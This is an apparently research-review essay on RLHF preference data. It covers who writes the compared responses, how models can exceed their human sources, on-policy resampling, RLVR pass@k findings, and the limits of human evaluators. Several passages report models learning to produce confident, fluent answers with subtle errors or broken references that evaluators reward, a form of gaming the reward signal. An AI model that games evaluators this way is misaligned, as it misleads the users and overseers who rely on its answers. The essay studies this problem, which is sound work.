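Evaluators can influence which of a model's responses stay in the dataset. Anthropic kept a comparison only if the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in which the annotator rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 and kept the three ratings closest to one another. It dropped the pair if these differed by more than two points or if anyone said neither response was valid.

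These are sensible ways to remove noise, but they could also remove the most difficult material. If most evaluators cannot follow a correct proof, they may give it weak or conflicting ratings, and the filter then drops the comparison. If a filter removed nine in ten of the comparisons that contained such proofs and hardly any others, the density ratio for a policy that produces them would rise about tenfold. The evaluators' ability to judge would then directly affect coverage, although their ability to write would still be irrelevant.

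Evaluators' choices also affected later responses in Anthropic's conversations, because crowdworkers continued each one from the response they had picked. Anthropic told those working on harmlessness to provoke the models and pick the more harmful response, so their conversations tended to become more harmful. Bai and colleagues thought this was useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

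### Sorting the datasets

| Dataset | Year | Source of responses | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation | 2020 | Models (78%) and Reddit users (22%) | Hired labellers |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | OpenAI's models | Contractors |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 2022 | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers |
| Stack Exchange | 2023 | Website users | Users' ratings |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 2023 | Reddit users | Reddit votes |
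| Llama 2 | 2023 | Meta's models | Annotators |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Meta's models, with some edits by annotators | Annotators |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 17 models | Annotators, many of them specialists |
| Hotel replies | 2026 | Hotel managers (preferred) and GPT-4 (rejected) | A rule that the manager's reply wins |

Nearly all the labels come from people, so the last column cannot tell a reader whether premise 2 is true. The third column can.

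Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organise their survey of training methods, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, around a similar question, which they call "trajectory provenance": whether responses come from the model in training or from somewhere else. They note that outside responses can show a model behaviour it would not reliably produce itself. Coverage requires a slightly different distinction, between responses people wrote and responses models generated. For a company training a new model today, the Stack Exchange and HelpSteer3-Preference responses would both come from outside, but only the Stack Exchange data is limited to what people wrote.

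The rule, then, is to ask who or what generated the responses, including any edits, before saying what a preference dataset covers.

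## How far a model trained on human text can go beyond it

Premise 2, that the data covers only what humans can do, is false for datasets in which models wrote the responses. But those models learned to write from human text, and often from human demonstrations too. A defender of the premise could therefore argue that their samples are indirectly human behaviour, and so still cover only what humans can do.

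A model that learned its abilities from human text may still do better than each of the people who wrote it. The text comes from millions of people who know different things and make different mistakes, and a model can combine what they wrote.

### Averaging out mistakes

The repair works in one idealised setting. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a group of experts, with a randomly chosen expert answering each question. A model that imitates the answers perfectly gives each possible answer the average of the probabilities the experts give it. Its score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's.

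Sampling at a low temperature can make a model play better than the people it imitates. Suppose that in some chess position every player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks at random among six poor moves, each with a 10 per cent chance. A perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. As the temperature falls towards zero, it plays the most probable move, which here is the best one, more and more often, until it plays that move every time.

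Zhang and colleagues show that sampling at low temperature amounts to a vote among the experts. The vote helps only if the experts make different mistakes. If the most common move were a mistake made by 45 per cent of players, a model at zero temperature would make it every time.

To test this, they trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. It didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings, so the models had to infer the position from the moves. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. If a model could not produce a legal move in five tries, it lost the game.

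At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player with a 500-point lead can expect about 95 per cent of the points, so the model capped at 1000 was far stronger than anyone whose games it had learned from. At a temperature of 1, where a model imitates, neither exceeded its cap.

Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

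The model with a rating cap of 1500 did not play above its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was not varied enough. In common positions, the players in that dataset chose a narrower range of moves than those in the other two. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, whereas a 1500 player lacks some of what a 2000 player knows. This explanation is plausible, but three datasets are weak evidence for it. Perhaps a model this small, playing without a board, cannot get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from.

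The experiment shows that a model can beat all the players it learned from, but not that it can beat all humans, since many people are rated above 1500. Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Choosing the right expert and combining what experts know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the chess effect skill denoising and adds two more ways a model can outperform the sources it imitates, skill selection and skill generalisation.

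Skill selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cook each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the answers in their own field and the other writes the rest, a perfect imitator scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78 per cent, in both fields, so it beats both experts on the even mix, even at a temperature of 1. The earlier proof does not rule this out, because it assumed that every expert was equally likely to answer every question.

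Skill generalisation means answering a question that none of the experts could answer, by combining facts that different experts know. One person may know who wrote a book, and another may know where that author was born. A model that learned from both might be able to give the birthplace of the book's author.

To study the three separately, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world by replacing the names in a network of real facts. They then created simulated experts, who each believed some true and some false claims about that world, and trained a language model on short paragraphs the experts wrote. Because the facts were fictional, the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

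In the denoising test, each expert knew a random share of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right 20 per cent of the time, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

In the selection test, each expert knew either 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy improved as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas.

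Generalisation was much harder. The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly, and its training data also included 80,000 examples that joined two facts known to the same expert. On questions that joined facts from different experts, it got 34 per cent right, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. Varying the wording of the paragraphs raised this to 37 per cent. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact first raised it to over 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues note that writing out the steps turns generalisation into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

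That last result matters for preference data because models now often write out their reasoning before they answer. A sampled response can be a chain of steps, each familiar to somebody, even if nobody has put them together before. If the chain is correct and the model produces it often enough, the data covers a response that no single source could have written.

The experts in these experiments are simulated, and the facts are simple enough to fit in a sentence. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, which means finding something the sources don't contain even in pieces. So the experiments show that a model can do better than any single source, but not how far beyond its sources it can go.

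### Possible but too rare to sample

Training on human text affects how likely a model is to give each response, and a possible response can be so unlikely that it never appears in practice.

A language model normally gives every string of tokens a probability above zero, so no response has an infinite density ratio. A response can still be so improbable that, in practice, the data does not cover it. Suppose a model produces a certain proof with a probability of one in a trillion. A million comparisons contain two million responses, and the chance that any of them is that proof is about one in 500,000.

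Long responses easily become this rare. Suppose a response has H steps, and at each one the target policy is C times as likely as the sampling policy to take the right step. (This C is a ratio for one step, not the concentrability coefficient.) The target policy is then C^H times as likely to produce the whole response. With C = 1.1 and H = 100, it is about 14,000 times as likely.

A small ratio per step grows into a large one over many steps. If the ratio is 1.1 per step, the model takes the right step ten times in 11, while the target always does. Only about one in 14,000 of the model's samples then gets all 100 steps right, and with 200 steps it is about one in 190 million. If the model improved a little and the ratio per step fell to 1.05, the ratio for 100 steps would drop from about 14,000 to about 130.

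Human writing sets the probability of each step in a model's response. If people hardly ever make a certain move in an argument, a model that imitates them will hardly ever make it either. If a response needs ten such moves, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the model has a one in 10^20 chance of making them all. The model may therefore never produce a strange but excellent response, even if every part of it appears somewhere in human text.

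This limit applies to unfamiliar and long responses, whether or not they are better than what the best human could write. For example, a model is very unlikely to produce an ordinary person's letter word for word. In the chess experiment, a low temperature got around the limit by making the model favor its most probable option at each move. Similarly, if a model has a ten in 11 chance of taking the right step at each of 100 steps, the right step is always the most probable one, so at zero temperature the model takes all 100. Developers can easily cover such a response by including low-temperature samples in their data, but a response is harder to cover when one of the right steps is not the most probable.

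Measured ratios are much larger than 14,000. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a chart from Anthropic's 2022 paper on its helpful and harmless assistant. According to Ye, Xiong and colleagues, the chart shows that the average density ratio between the model in training and its starting point exceeded e^25, or about 72 billion, during RLHF.

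They also measured the KL divergence between two of Google's models, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it, on 15,000 prompts, to imitate the common situation in which developers use one model's responses to train another. The average was 456.4, which corresponds to a typical density ratio with 199 digits. They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios", and that nobody should expect to learn the best policy from a fixed dataset.

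These ratios alone don't justify such a strong conclusion. A density ratio compares exact strings, so two models that give the same answer in different words can look extremely far apart. If the reward model scores such answers equally, the concentrability coefficient can be far below the limit this ratio sets. The ratios also don't measure human ability, since all the models learned largely from human text.

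### Sampling again from the improved model

Developers can cover more of these rare responses by collecting new comparisons from partly trained models. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic and Meta typically did this about once a week, with crowdworkers comparing responses from the newest models. Meta trained Llama 2 this way.

The earlier example with four responses shows how quickly coverage can move. The rewards of A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose that each round learns these rewards exactly, multiplies each response's probability by e^reward, and rescales. (This is the formula for training with a penalty of strength 1 for drifting from the previous round's model.)

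| Round | A | B | C | D | Density ratio for "always D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 18% | 2% | 50 |
| 1 | 16% | 27% | 44% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 2% | 11% | 48% | 39% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 30% | 67% | 1.5 |

Each round needs new judgements from the evaluators. Response E, which the model never gave, stays at zero throughout, because zero times anything is zero.

Earlier theory, including a 2024 paper by Song and colleagues, mostly treated the sampling policy's coverage as fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how coverage changes during training. "On-policy" means the responses come from the current version of the model. The paper studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

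They prove that if each batch is large enough, every update brings the policy into a region around the target where coverage is better than before. The next batch is then more informative, which makes the next update more accurate. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

On-policy DPO can need far fewer comparisons than a learner that samples only from the starting model. Let C be the coverage number for the starting model, R the possible distance to the target and ε the permitted error. The learner that samples only from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about the greater of C × log(R/ε) and R²/ε². With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants, on-policy DPO needs about 39,000 comparisons instead of a million.

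The theorem makes some strong assumptions, including a simple linear form for the policy and evaluators who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Sampling again also speeds up only what comes after the first useful batch. The first batch comes from the starting model, so it still needs about C comparisons to be of any use.

In practice, the gains are smaller. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, using a reward model to choose between responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0 per cent. Three passes over a fixed set of its own responses raised this to 41.3 per cent. Training on new responses in each round raised it to 39.8 per cent after one round, 43.2 after two and 45.4 after three.

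Ye and colleagues found a bigger difference with another model of similar size and a related method. Their model won 9.4 per cent of the time after training on a fixed dataset and 17.7 per cent after three rounds of new samples. They also used the best of four samples as one side of each comparison, so the improvement did not come from the repeated rounds alone.

### What can go wrong with repeated sampling

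Over enough rounds, the process in the table would remove almost all variety from the model's responses. After ten, the model would give D 99.96 per cent of the time, so later data would contain almost no comparisons that could reveal a mistake about D. That would be fine if D were truly the best response and one answer were enough.

This happens because each round measures drift from the previous round's model, so the preference for D builds up. Kim and colleagues criticise REBEL, an existing method, for this. In their test, REBEL's win rate rose to 43.8 per cent in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, while a corrected version kept improving to 44.1. These differences are small, so they are only weak evidence for the prediction. On-policy DPO avoids the problem by always measuring drift from the original model. Its target therefore stays fixed, and new samples only help the learner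 find it more accurately.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) examine the problem more generally by looking at three choices: how closely the reference model follows the latest model, what share of responses the latest model supplies, and how strongly each update follows the preferences. Increasing all three can cause two kinds of failure.

If people's preferences form a consistent ranking, the policy can collapse onto the top-ranked response. In the paper's model, this always happens if the reference fully follows the latest policy. Anchoring the reference to the original model prevents total collapse, but strong updates can still bring the policy very close to it.

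If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. People might prefer the first response to the second for its accuracy, the second to the third for its clarity, and the third to the first for its tone. Whichever response the model favours, people prefer another, so training keeps shifting the policy from one to the next. Smaller updates, a fixed reference and some responses from an older source can all restore stability.

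Chen, He and colleagues tested this on preferences derived from NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset, with four responses per prompt. They used 118 cases with circular preferences and 4,924 with consistent rankings, and both failures became more severe as they increased the settings. They simulated policies over four fixed responses and did not train language models. To create the preferences, they picked a quality such as clarity at random for each pair of responses, which makes circular preferences more likely than if people had judged every pair by the same standard.

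Repeated sampling helps good responses that have already appeared, but with small batches it can make those that haven't appeared rarer. The formulas leave out this risk. In the table's starting distribution, a batch of 20 responses has about a 67 per cent chance of containing no D. A strong update towards C might then make D rarer still, and the next batch would be even less likely to include it.

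### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether training can ever lead a model to produce something like response E. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, usually to a mathematics problem. RLVR is useful for studying this question because evaluators' mistakes have little effect on the results.

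The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k is closer to coverage because it counts the problems the model can solve given enough attempts.

A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues set out the sceptical case. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the study as finding that RLVR often raised pass@1 without raising pass@k at large k, and sometimes lowered pass@k. The training seemed to make the model better at giving answers it could already find, while some of its rarer solutions disappeared.

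Later experiments have found the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. That fall is one problem in 30, so it is weak evidence on its own. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Its success rate on a single attempt was 23.5 per cent, so these solutions were not very rare. The same paper found that longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning.

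*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also cites a theoretical argument for this side. Davis and Recht proved that algorithms of this kind make no progress if the starting model can never give a correct answer, as with response E. But "never" in the proof means a probability of exactly zero, which real models seldom assign to any response.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, question the sceptics' interpretation of a fall in pass@k. Training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is almost 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers. Most updates go to problems like this, so pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to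 solve new ones.

Their results fit this account. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from 5 to 20 passes over the training problems raised pass@1 on two hard tests only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2 to 70.6. In the same kind of run, the trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it failed on a larger number that the starting model had solved. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the starting model's level.

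This is good evidence that there were some gains despite the overall fall, but it cannot show that the original model could never solve these problems. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some "unsolvable" problems were probably ones the model rarely solved. No finite number of failures can prove that a model never solves a problem, which is partly why the dispute has lasted.

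*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, finds that how far a model can go beyond human text varies with the starting model, the task and the length of training. It cites ProRL, a long training effort that kept extending what a model could solve on some hard coding tasks but levelled off on others. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more practical distinction between making useful behaviour reliably reachable and improving behaviour that is already within reach. By that standard, making a one-in-a-million solution common counts as an extension.

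Even if the sceptics are right, premise 2 does not follow. If training only makes rare responses common, the trained model is limited to the best the starting model can do over many attempts. The chess models and the simulated experts show that this limit can be higher than the level of every source the model learned from, and the pass@k results give no evidence that it is at human level.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) examines when training finds a rare response. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games played by a program, so they knew exactly what the models had learned from. In the games, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, it is best to switch to the hammer. The researchers varied how often the training games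 showed a timely switch, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000.

When the switch appeared in the games once in 23 decisions, reinforcement learning with small groups of attempts taught it in nine runs out of ten. When it appeared once in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs learned it. Training instead cut the small probability those models gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

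Whether a run learned to switch to the new action depended on how often that action was expected to succeed during training. The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem, and the model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt switches and succeeds. The chance that a run learned the switch was 10% when ten groups with a successful switch were expected, 50% when about 35 were expected, and 90% when 80 were expected.

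Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts in groups of eight, and the right action wins once in 10,000 attempts. About ten groups will contain a win, so the run will probably fail. With four times as many attempts, about 41 groups will contain a win, and with eight times as many, about 82. The researchers found a similar result when they gave their failed case four or eight times the budget. 15 of 20 runs then learned the switch, so the action had been too rare for the original budget, not impossible to discover.

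The models were tiny and the puzzles simple, so the figure of 35 may not carry over to large language models. Successful runs usually learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine types of obstacle at once. In one run, the model never tried that tool on one of the types during training, yet its probability of using it there rose by 93 percentage points. The formula with e^reward does not predict this, because it treats each response separately, whereas a neural network can apply what it learns about one case to others.

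## Judging a response one could not have written

When a model writes the responses, the data can cover answers that no evaluator could have written. This helps only if evaluators can tell that those answers are good. If an excellent proof appears once in every 50 responses, but evaluators choose it no more often than the flawed proof it is compared with, their choices provide no training signal in its favour.

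Suppose an evaluator compares two responses, at least one of which is better than anything they could write. If they choose the better response more than half the time in such comparisons, they can judge beyond their own writing. Even quite unreliable evaluators can be useful, because their errors tend to cancel out if they are independent. If 101 evaluators are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if they lean towards the worse response, and each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time.

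Recognizing that a response is better than one's own best is easier than ranking two such responses. In the earlier example, responses A to D have rewards of 1 to 4, and people can write only A and B. Suppose evaluators can see that C and D are both better than B but can't tell which of the two is better. If training keeps only C and D, without changing their relative probabilities, the model's average reward will be 3.1, compared with 2 for the best response people can write and 4 for the best response in the data.

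### When people can tell

Sometimes people recognise quality at once. Someone who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has landed one, and a reader can usually say which of two summaries is clearer without being able to write either. For clarity, the reader's reaction is close to the true reward, because a clear summary is one that readers find clear. Accuracy is different because the reader has to compare the summary with the original to judge it.

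Other responses take effort to check. A mathematician can follow a short proof line by line even if they could not have found it, and a programmer can run tests on code that someone else wrote. These checks can miss errors. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, a program has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 random tests.

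Evaluators may also fail to check things they could easily check. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only responses that were honest as well as helpful. The crowdworkers still often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, even though they could have found this out by clicking on them. Evaluators' labels therefore reflect, at most, what they are able to judge.

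Evaluators have no reliable way to judge some responses. Two forecasts of the world in 20 years may both be well argued, and an evaluator can't tell from the texts which is right. The evaluator can look up how well each forecaster has done before, but would then be judging the forecaster, which may not help with an unusual forecast.

Research plans can be almost as hard to judge. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts' scores for research ideas predicted the results of carrying them out. Experts had already scored a set of ideas for language model research, some from researchers and others from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024. The new study recruited 43 researchers, who each carried out one randomly assigned idea. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers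 then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Effectiveness, out of 10 | Score before the work | Score after the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |

With only 43 projects, the human ideas' lead after the work could be due to chance, but the much larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is unlikely to be. The scores before and after the work were also only weakly correlated in most cases, so the steady average for human ideas does not mean that the experts had judged each idea well.

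The AI system is now old and newer models may have better ideas, but the experiment is useful mainly as evidence about judges. The experts systematically overrated ideas from one source, and asking more experts would not have corrected that. If they had been labelling comparisons for RLHF, they would have taught the model to produce plans that sound effective.

Whether people can judge a response they could not have written depends on the evaluator as well as the task. A mathematician can check a two-page proof in an afternoon, while most people could not check it at all.

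### Meta's case for comparisons

In a passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision", Touvron and colleagues argue that people can judge responses they could not have written. They first note that even skilled annotators vary a great deal in how they write. A model trained to imitate their demonstrations therefore learns the bad answers along with the good ones, and it can perform no better than the best annotators write.

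Touvron and colleagues think people are more consistent when comparing two answers than when writing one. The reward model therefore quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores, and training makes them rarer. The model may also write answers that even the best annotators would not have written, but people can still say which of two such answers they prefer. The paper compares this to art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists.

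Much of this argument holds even if people can't judge responses that are better than any they could write. Suppose evaluators in the four-response example can tell only that A is bad. If training removes A and keeps the others in proportion, the model's average reward rises from 1.72 to 2.44, which is higher than the reward of the best response people can write. So if a model already gives good answers some of the time, annotators who can only recognize poor answers can still train it to give better answers, on average, than they could write themselves.

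The skill of the best annotators is only an approximate limit on a model trained to imitate them. Two of the chess models beat every player they had learned from when their moves were sampled at a low temperature, and pretraining also gives a language model information that its annotators don't have.

The comparison with art is weaker evidence than it seems that people can judge responses they could not have written. A painting's quality arguably depends largely on whether people appreciate it, which limits how wrong critics can be, whereas a medical diagnosis can be wrong however much people like it. The comparison therefore fits responses whose quality people recognise at once, but is little evidence that they can judge others.

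Meta's evidence is also thin. The researchers compared 180 handwritten demonstrations with a model's samples and found that the samples were "often competitive". They gave no win rate, and a competitive sample may be no better than the handwritten one. The model had learned only from demonstrations, so the result shows how well imitation can work but not what comparisons add to it. The check also did not test whether annotators could rank answers that were better than their own. Because the model could already produce similar answers, the result does support Meta's decision to spend less on writing.

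Other results suggest that judgements become less informative as models improve. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted annotators' choices 80.7 per cent of the time when they called one response "significantly better", but only 54.7 per cent of the time when they saw almost no difference. Annotators also agreed with one another less on close pairs. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models became less accurate when both responses had high scores. They suggest three reasons: telling sophisticated answers apart takes more ability, the data contains fewer of them, and two very good answers are usually close in quality. Only the first concerns the limits of judgement, and the results can't show how much it contributes.

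### A contest with hired writers

Bai and colleagues compared their models directly with human writers. They hired freelancers with good records on Upwork to write close to ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. They then removed the assistant's last response from each conversation and had two models each write a replacement. One model was trained with RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other for helpfulness alone.

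Each model produced 17 responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the one their preference model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers then ranked the writer's response against the two from the models. They preferred the helpful and harmless model to the writers 56 per cent of the time, and the helpful-only model to the writers 51 per cent.

These wins are narrow: under Bradley–Terry, a 56 per cent win rate corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24. Even 1,000 comparisons would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so a 51 per cent win rate is effectively a tie. Taking the middle response of 17 also filtered out the models' occasional bad answers, but the writers' answers had no such filter.

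Bai and colleagues are cautious about the result. They call many of the writers' prompts "softball questions" and think they could have come up with many others on which people would do better. Many of the conversations also seem unrealistic to them because the answers would have little practical value. They expect their models to fall well short of a capable human assistant working through chat.

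Some of the model's wins look deserved. Asked to explain fracking, the human writer admitted not knowing exactly how it works and gave a misleading statistic, while the model explained the method and set out the arguments on each side. But the model's answer to a question about the origin of the word "gaol" contained small mistakes that, according to Bai and colleagues, most readers would miss without a reference book. They conclude that training stops penalising errors properly once the errors are subtle enough.

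The test could not detect this problem, because crowdworkers both supplied the comparisons used to train the model and judged whether it beat the writers. If crowdworkers tend to prefer confident answers with hidden mistakes, training will produce more such answers and the test will count them as wins. The win rate of 56 per cent shows that the model learned what crowdworkers like, but showing that its answers were better would have required checking them in another way.

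Different judges might also have given a different result. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored answers from AI systems over three rounds. They rated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also sometimes gave answers high scores for fluency, length and apparent completeness without noticing the errors in them. Different evaluators gave different reasons for the same score. If the preference for dense, fluent answers is widely shared, adding more evaluators won't remove it.

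### Flaws that nobody notices

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defends his early work on RLHF at OpenAI but accepts that the method has a basic difficulty. People have to judge a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and, he writes, "Evaluating consequences is hard." This training stops a model from doing things that look bad, but it can miss bad actions that look fine.

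Christiano does not conclude that the approach must fail. He thinks nearly all the arguments for failure apply only to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond. He wants more work on getting correct answers from AI systems when people can't easily judge the results and no other feedback is available. He suggests giving evaluators better tools and studying how training on questions with clear answers carries over to questions without them.

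In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that Christiano is still too optimistic. As Wentworth understands him, Christiano believes checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. Wentworth replies that most things in his house, from his refrigerator to his flip-flops, probably have flaws he would have paid to avoid. He bought them anyway because he did not know what to look for. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

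This argument also applies when evaluators compare responses. If both responses have the same unnoticed flaw, the choice between them gives no information about it. If only one has the flaw, evaluators choose on other grounds, so across many comparisons the flaw isn't penalized. They can even favor the flawed response if avoiding the flaw makes a response longer or less confident.

A reply below Wentworth's post points out that a buyer doesn't need to find the best possible refrigerator, only one that makes life better without too much research. Similarly, RLHF can improve a model through the qualities people do notice. The disagreement is then about how much of the remaining quality is hidden. The same commenter finds that a closer look at popular products mostly turns up clever features, but household goods are weak evidence about model responses. The amount hidden probably also differs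 between a summary and a research plan.

### Judging before the results are in

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object that in ordinary RLHF, an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen what it leads to. They call this "human prejudgement" and say that it usually caps performance, because the system can't discover better strategies that the rater fails to appreciate.

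"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes replacing human prejudgement of responses with grounded rewards, which measure the effects of those responses. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more while a formal proving system checked its work.

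People can still provide grounded rewards if they judge a response by its consequences, as when someone eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty. An expert who predicts the taste from the recipe is prejudging it. By this standard, a programmer who runs two programs before choosing between them is already giving partly grounded feedback.

The ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe is a real human limit, but it doesn't support premise 2, the claim that the data covers only what humans can do. The ceiling depends on what raters can appreciate, which may be well beyond what they can write. The evaluators who couldn't tell C from D still raised the model's average to 3.1, although no person could write anything worth more than 2. Calling the ceiling "impenetrable" also seems too strong, since raters can learn from earlier results and change their minds about what works.

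Waiting for results also has drawbacks. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, testing 43 ideas took about 4,400 hours of expert work. A 20-year forecast can't be fully checked until 20 years have passed. Grounded measures can also be poor substitutes for what people want, as when a tutor raises exam scores without teaching much of the language. Silver and Sutton propose that the system use users' reports of their satisfaction to adjust which measurements it pursues. People would still decide what counts as success, but only after living with the consequences.

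### Do people judge worst what they cannot do?

If evaluators judge badly whenever they could not have done the task themselves, model-written responses will be least useful where they go beyond human ability. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports evidence of a link between a language model's ability to do a task and its ability to judge responses to it.

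They took answers to 500 difficult questions, many about programming or mathematics, and had a model make four corrupted versions of each answer, inserting a different type of error each time. In one example, the error turned a command that deletes inactive user accounts into one that deletes every account. The same model and a smaller one then both tried to improve the answers, once with feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without.

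The researchers tested judging by having the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, choose between two answers from the smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The answer written with feedback had fixed an error, and the other had not. Gemini picked the corrected answer 87.7 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2 per cent of the time when it had needed feedback.

The ability to write a correction and the ability to judge one are linked, but only loosely. An accuracy of 72.2 per cent is far better than guessing, particularly as the judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a mistake. So the model usually recognised a correction that it had failed to make unaided. The gap may also exist simply because obscure errors are hard for anyone to fix or notice.

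Another result suggests that the judges struggled mainly because other differences between the answers distracted them. When an inserted error was the only difference, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the original answer over the corrupted copy at least 96 per cent of the time. It chose correctly just 54.6 per cent of the time on pairs from Gemini 3 Flash in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the error. Those answers differed in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favoured stylistic changes over substantive corrections.

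*S2J* (2025) also reports that models that are better at solving problems are better at judging answers to them, and concludes that solving ability limits judging ability. But the models often misjudged answers to problems they could solve. The paper proposes training the judge to solve the problem itself before choosing, much like asking a human evaluator to make the effort to check.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to people. The best evidence comes from de Alfaro and Shavlovsky, who studied 113,169 reviews that students wrote of one another's coursework and found only a weak correlation between how accurately students graded and how good their own work was. This counts against the way Bai and colleagues chose their crowdworkers, which was largely by spot-checking their writing, on the assumption that people who write well also judge well.

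The coursework study does not contradict the result for language models, because it compares different judges, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared easier and harder questions for the same judge. The two agree that difficulty matters, since large grading errors in the coursework study had more to do with submissions that were hard to grade than with careless or inaccurate students. But students were mostly grading work at roughly their own level, so the study can't show how well people judge work far above that level.

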